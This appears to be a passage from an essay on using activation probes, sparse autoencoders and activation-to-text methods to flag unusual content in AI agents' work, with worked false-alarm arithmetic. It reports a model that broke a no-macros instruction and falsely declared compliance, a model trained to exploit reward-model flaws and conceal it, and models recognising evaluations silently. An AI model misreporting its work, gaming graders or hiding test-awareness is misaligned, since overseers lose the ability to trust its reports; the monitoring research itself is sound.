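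Recording activations would add little time. Xu and colleagues measured an extra 2.3 milliseconds per response, about 0.15% of the time taken to generate it. Reviewing the strategies would probably take the most time, especially if several reviewers had to judge each one to show how far they agree.

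## From a high score to a useful alert

When the thing reviewers are looking for is rare, nearly all of a detector's alerts will be false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations out of a million contain something that matters, and a monitor has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, about what the best monitor built on Gemma 2 9B averaged on MOOD. It flags 45 of the 100 real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so about 1 in 223 alerts is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 837 hours to find the 45 cases.

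The arithmetic is easier to see as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{real alerts}}{\text{false alerts}}=\frac{\text{real cases}}{\text{harmless conversations}}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

The first factor on the right is about 1/10,000 and the second is 45. For half the alerts to be real, the second factor would have to be about 10,000, so a monitor with 45% recall would need a false positive rate of 0.0045%. Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 100 cases would send reviewers about 100 false alarms for each real one if it still flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

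### Adding a second check

Suppose a language model then reads every flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 40 real alerts and 100 false ones, so 29% are real and a person can read them all in 12 hours. This second step doesn't recover the 55 cases that the first monitor missed.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to odd formatting, the second might let through half of the false alarms, which would leave 5,000. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), combining a probe with a language model that read the text improved performance even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that their errors differ. The paper also points out that a false alarm at the first stage wastes only computation, and that people could do the second check.

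In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers accept the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low, and pass only the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they passed on about 8% of cases, the error rate was lower than for either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large. Skipping the second check on very high scores makes sense for a probe trained on labeled attacks, but gibberish and unfamiliar languages can get the highest novelty scores, so a novelty detector's top-scoring cases would need that check too.

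### When harmless traffic changes

A false positive rate of 1% applies to the conversations that the operator used to set the threshold, and next month's conversations may be different. The table shows what happens if some of the million conversations are in a language for which the monitor flags 98.4% of harmless conversations, as it did for Swahili.

| Share of conversations in the new language | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
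|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,999 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 19,739 | 45 | 0.23% |
| 5% | 58,699 | 45 | 0.08% |

The operator could keep the workload steady by always flagging the highest-scoring 1% of recent traffic. But text in the new language could then take up all the alerts, and recall would fall toward zero while the number of alerts stayed the same.

With a fixed threshold, the operator would at least see the alerts double. To find out whether the extra alerts are harmless, people have to label some of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that needs few human labels because it combines them with many labels from a language model. In a question-answering test with drifting data, the method's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step. But it tracks a whole system's performance over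 time, so it could warn an operator that a monitor needs recalibrating but wouldn't pick out individual conversations worth reading.

### Lists of features

A reviewer could work faster with a short description of what the flagged activations contain. An SAE can supply a list of active features, each with a label. A language model writes each label by comparing texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, and describing what the strong ones have in common. To test the label, the model can mark where the concept appears in other texts, and software can check how well the marks match the feature's activity.

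Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did poorly. On the 113 tasks in one, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that read SAE features did no better than classifiers that read the activations directly. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE. These results aren't surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activations.

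Peng and colleagues argue that both evaluations test the wrong thing because they name the concept in advance, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to list concepts that predict which headlines attract readers and concepts that distinguish the parties' speeches in Congress. The features from those speeches range from criticism of congressional inaction to mentions of a person named Katie or Kathryn.

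A reviewer with a flagged letter is in the same position, since the detector doesn't indicate what to look for. But Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher couldn't have specified the answer beforehand, so the concept itself can be as ordinary as surprise. Learning that surprise predicts clicks is a discovery about headlines, and it doesn't show that an SAE can represent an idea nobody has had before.

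A separately trained SAE may not be necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons to detect harmful text. They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activated it most and at its effect on the model's output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers given labeled examples. Someone still had to know that harmful text was the target. They also compared a fine-tuned model with its original version, neuron by neuron, which is closer to discovery and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

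### Concepts that don't fit the task

A list of active features is easier to interpret alongside a description of the task. Anomalous concept detection is a proposal to flag active concepts unrelated to what an AI system appears to be doing. If an agent is meant to be booking a holiday and its features for bioweapons are active, something may be wrong even if all its messages look normal. An SAE would list the active features, and a second model would compare them with the task.

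The proposal assumes that a system solving one problem won't use concepts from another. But it is often hard to tell which concepts are relevant to a problem. For example, a system that protects people from bioweapons has to represent bioweapons. Training a model until the alarms stop is also risky, because the model might learn to pursue a hidden task using only concepts that look relevant.

One suggested test is to tell a model to end each answer with an animal fact related to the question. If a user asks about rainbows, features for animals should become active before the fact appears. The experimenter would have to rule out features that are active only because the instruction mentions animals.

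This approach could suit new ideas made of familiar parts. For example, comparing concepts with the task might have flagged the OpenAI model's use of algebraic number theory on a problem about distances between points. It would presumably also flag many jokes, analogies and digressions.

### Turning activations into sentences

A sentence can express how concepts relate, unlike a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for translating activations into text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single token's activations and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone.

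Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes snippets of text, concentrating on what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activations at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to go from the summary back to the activations.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor recovers the activations well, and the reconstructor improves at the same time. A penalty helps keep the text readable.

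If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average vector, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{mean of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Always answering with the average vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage scores about 0.3 to 0.4, and the second scores 0.6 to 0.8.

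Nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true, so the researchers looked for outside evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used them and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output didn't. In both cases, the concept that revealed the problem had no obvious connection to the task.

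The researchers also checked whether the descriptions could show that a model represents its situation as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 actual evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the method found less than simply reading the text did, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model wrote about being tested.

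Many claims in the descriptions are false. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

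The descriptions are also slow to produce, at around 500 tokens for each token described. Describing 50 tokens from each of a million conversations would require generating 25 billion tokens. Doing the same for only the 10,044 flagged conversations in the opening example would require about 250 million.

### Whether an old vocabulary can describe a new idea

"Charge each car for its empty seats" uses only familiar words, and an SAE would probably need no new feature to represent it. The letter might activate features for cars, prices and passengers, all common in the newspaper's archive. A different proposal, "Pay each driver who fills the empty seats", might activate the same features.

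If the newspaper looked for pairs of features that have never been active together, it would find far too many. An SAE with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs. If two unrelated features are each active in 2% of letters, the expected number of letters containing both in an archive of 1,000 is 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that none does. A letter with 50 active features has 1,225 pairs, so it could easily contain hundreds that are new to the archive and mean nothing.

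A test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows a different weakness of fixed vocabularies. They used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The model had learned about these supposed flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, from invented documents. An AI auditor had to explain the model's odd habits. With an SAE trained on general text, the auditor found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. It could find the connection with the verbalizer, without seeing any of the model's training data.

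The verbalizer's own training hadn't included the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model trained on them, so it already contained the idea. The result is good evidence that text can express something an SAE's features miss, provided the model has learned it. The test doesn't cover the harder case of an idea that first appears in the middle of an agent's work.

The known errors also make new arguments harder to find. A description that gets the theme right and the details wrong might say that the letter about empty seats proposes charging drivers to reduce traffic. That is true, but an editor relying on it would file the letter with the ones about parking fees.

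The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, needs less computation because it converts a layer's activations into likely words with a single linear calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that better shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens produces separate words instead of sentences, so, like an SAE, it is poor at showing how concepts relate.

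The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is an unreliable sign of novelty, because it can be zero for a new idea and nonzero for noise. Suppose the SAE has one direction for prices and another for passengers, and a letter's activations are the sum of the two. The SAE can rebuild them exactly, even if no earlier letter combined the two subjects. A typo that pushes the activations in a direction the SAE can't represent produces an error, although it adds no idea.

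The verbalizer's reconstruction error is large even on ordinary text, since an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20% to 40% of the variance is missing. Suppose the error is normally distributed across texts, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a new argument adds 5 points. The AUROC is then only about 0.64. The newspaper might do better with a narrower comparison. It could give the reconstructor a description of the nearest familiar argument, then add the new claim and check whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

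### Models that notice changes in their own activations

If models could tell when their own activations were unusual, an operator might ask them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B could do this. Researchers computed vectors for 500 concepts, including bread, justice and orchids, and added them one at a time to the model's activations at layer 37 of 62. They told the model about the experiment and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

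At one injection strength, the model reported 10.8% of the injections and correctly named the concept in 4.6% of cases, with no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment gave an even larger improvement on new concepts without adding false alarms.

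The mechanism resembles a novelty detector inside the model. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the model. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first became able to tell the difference when it was trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers.

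This is weak evidence about new ideas, for three reasons. First, bread and justice are familiar concepts, and the activations were unusual because someone had injected these concepts where they didn't fit the context. An idea that a model develops while working would grow out of the context, so the same features might not respond to it. Second, when the researchers asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it caught fewer of them and gave more false alarms. An operator would have to ask this more general question. Third, a method that gives no false alarms in an experiment could still give many over a million conversations. Even 1,000 trials without one would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms.

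*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the original experiments, says the most ordinary explanation for its results is a collection of separate circuits, each with one narrow ability. It found no evidence of a general mechanism that answers arbitrary questions about the model's thoughts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later traced the detection of injections to a small circuit that recurs in three model families. The second paper argues that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it directly into an answer. Neither paper tests whether a model can recognize that a thought is original.

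### Monitors in use

Google already uses probes that read activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its research on Gemini probes informed their deployment. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly to catch misaligned behavior as it happens. Both efforts target misuse and misbehavior rather than good new ideas.

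Researchers are interested in activations partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Less informative reasoning would weaken tools such as Hodoscope, which read only what agents write and do. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate activation monitors.

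The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. It describes alerts as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review. The right choice depends on how many false alarms a monitor raises for each real case. A safeguard that blocked every conversation flagged by the first monitor in the opening example would stop 222 harmless ones for each real case, so an alert at that stage should at most trigger another check.

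### From the score to a person

An operator who wants to find unanticipated strategies in a million passages of agents' work could combine these methods, starting with the score and ending with a reviewer.

The first step is to fix the detector and score short windows of text instead of whole runs, so that a long routine transcript doesn't dilute the score of a new idea. One of the Gemini probes averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The highest-scoring window also shows a reviewer where to look. But a long run has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run with 1,000 independent windows has a 63% chance of at least one. The operator should therefore set separate thresholds for runs of different lengths.

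Next, a language model rewrites each flagged passage in plain prose of a standard length and language, and the detector scores it again against reference passages that have gone through the same rewriting. This should remove most of the effect that typos, odd layouts and foreign languages have on the score. The rewriting may also turn a strange idea into a familiar one, so it's worth having a person read the originals of a few passages whose scores fall sharply.

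The verbalizer then describes several tokens in and around the flagged window, and software keeps the themes that recur. The software also finds the most similar earlier alerts and shows what reviewers decided about them. A reviewer can then settle a hundred alerts about the same new file format with one decision. Because the descriptions capture themes more reliably than details, the software should close an alert automatically only if the passage itself, and not just its description, closely matches one that a reviewer has already judged harmless.

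With invented but plausible pass rates, the numbers might look like this:

| After this step | Real cases left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 45 | 9,999 |
| Rewriting and scoring again | 40 | 2,000 |
| Describing and comparing with past cases | 36 | 200 |

Reviewers would read 236 passages in about 20 hours, and 15% of the passages would be worth the time. Each reviewer should see the original passage before the description, since a confident but false description could influence the decision. The reviewer records what the passage contains and whether it was new, and later searches use that record.

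The operator would still not know about the 64 cases the system missed. A random sample of 1,000 discarded passages would have only about a 6% chance of including even one of them. To estimate recall, the operator would have to plant known examples among the agents' work and count how many reach a reviewer. Those examples can only be strategies somebody has already thought of.
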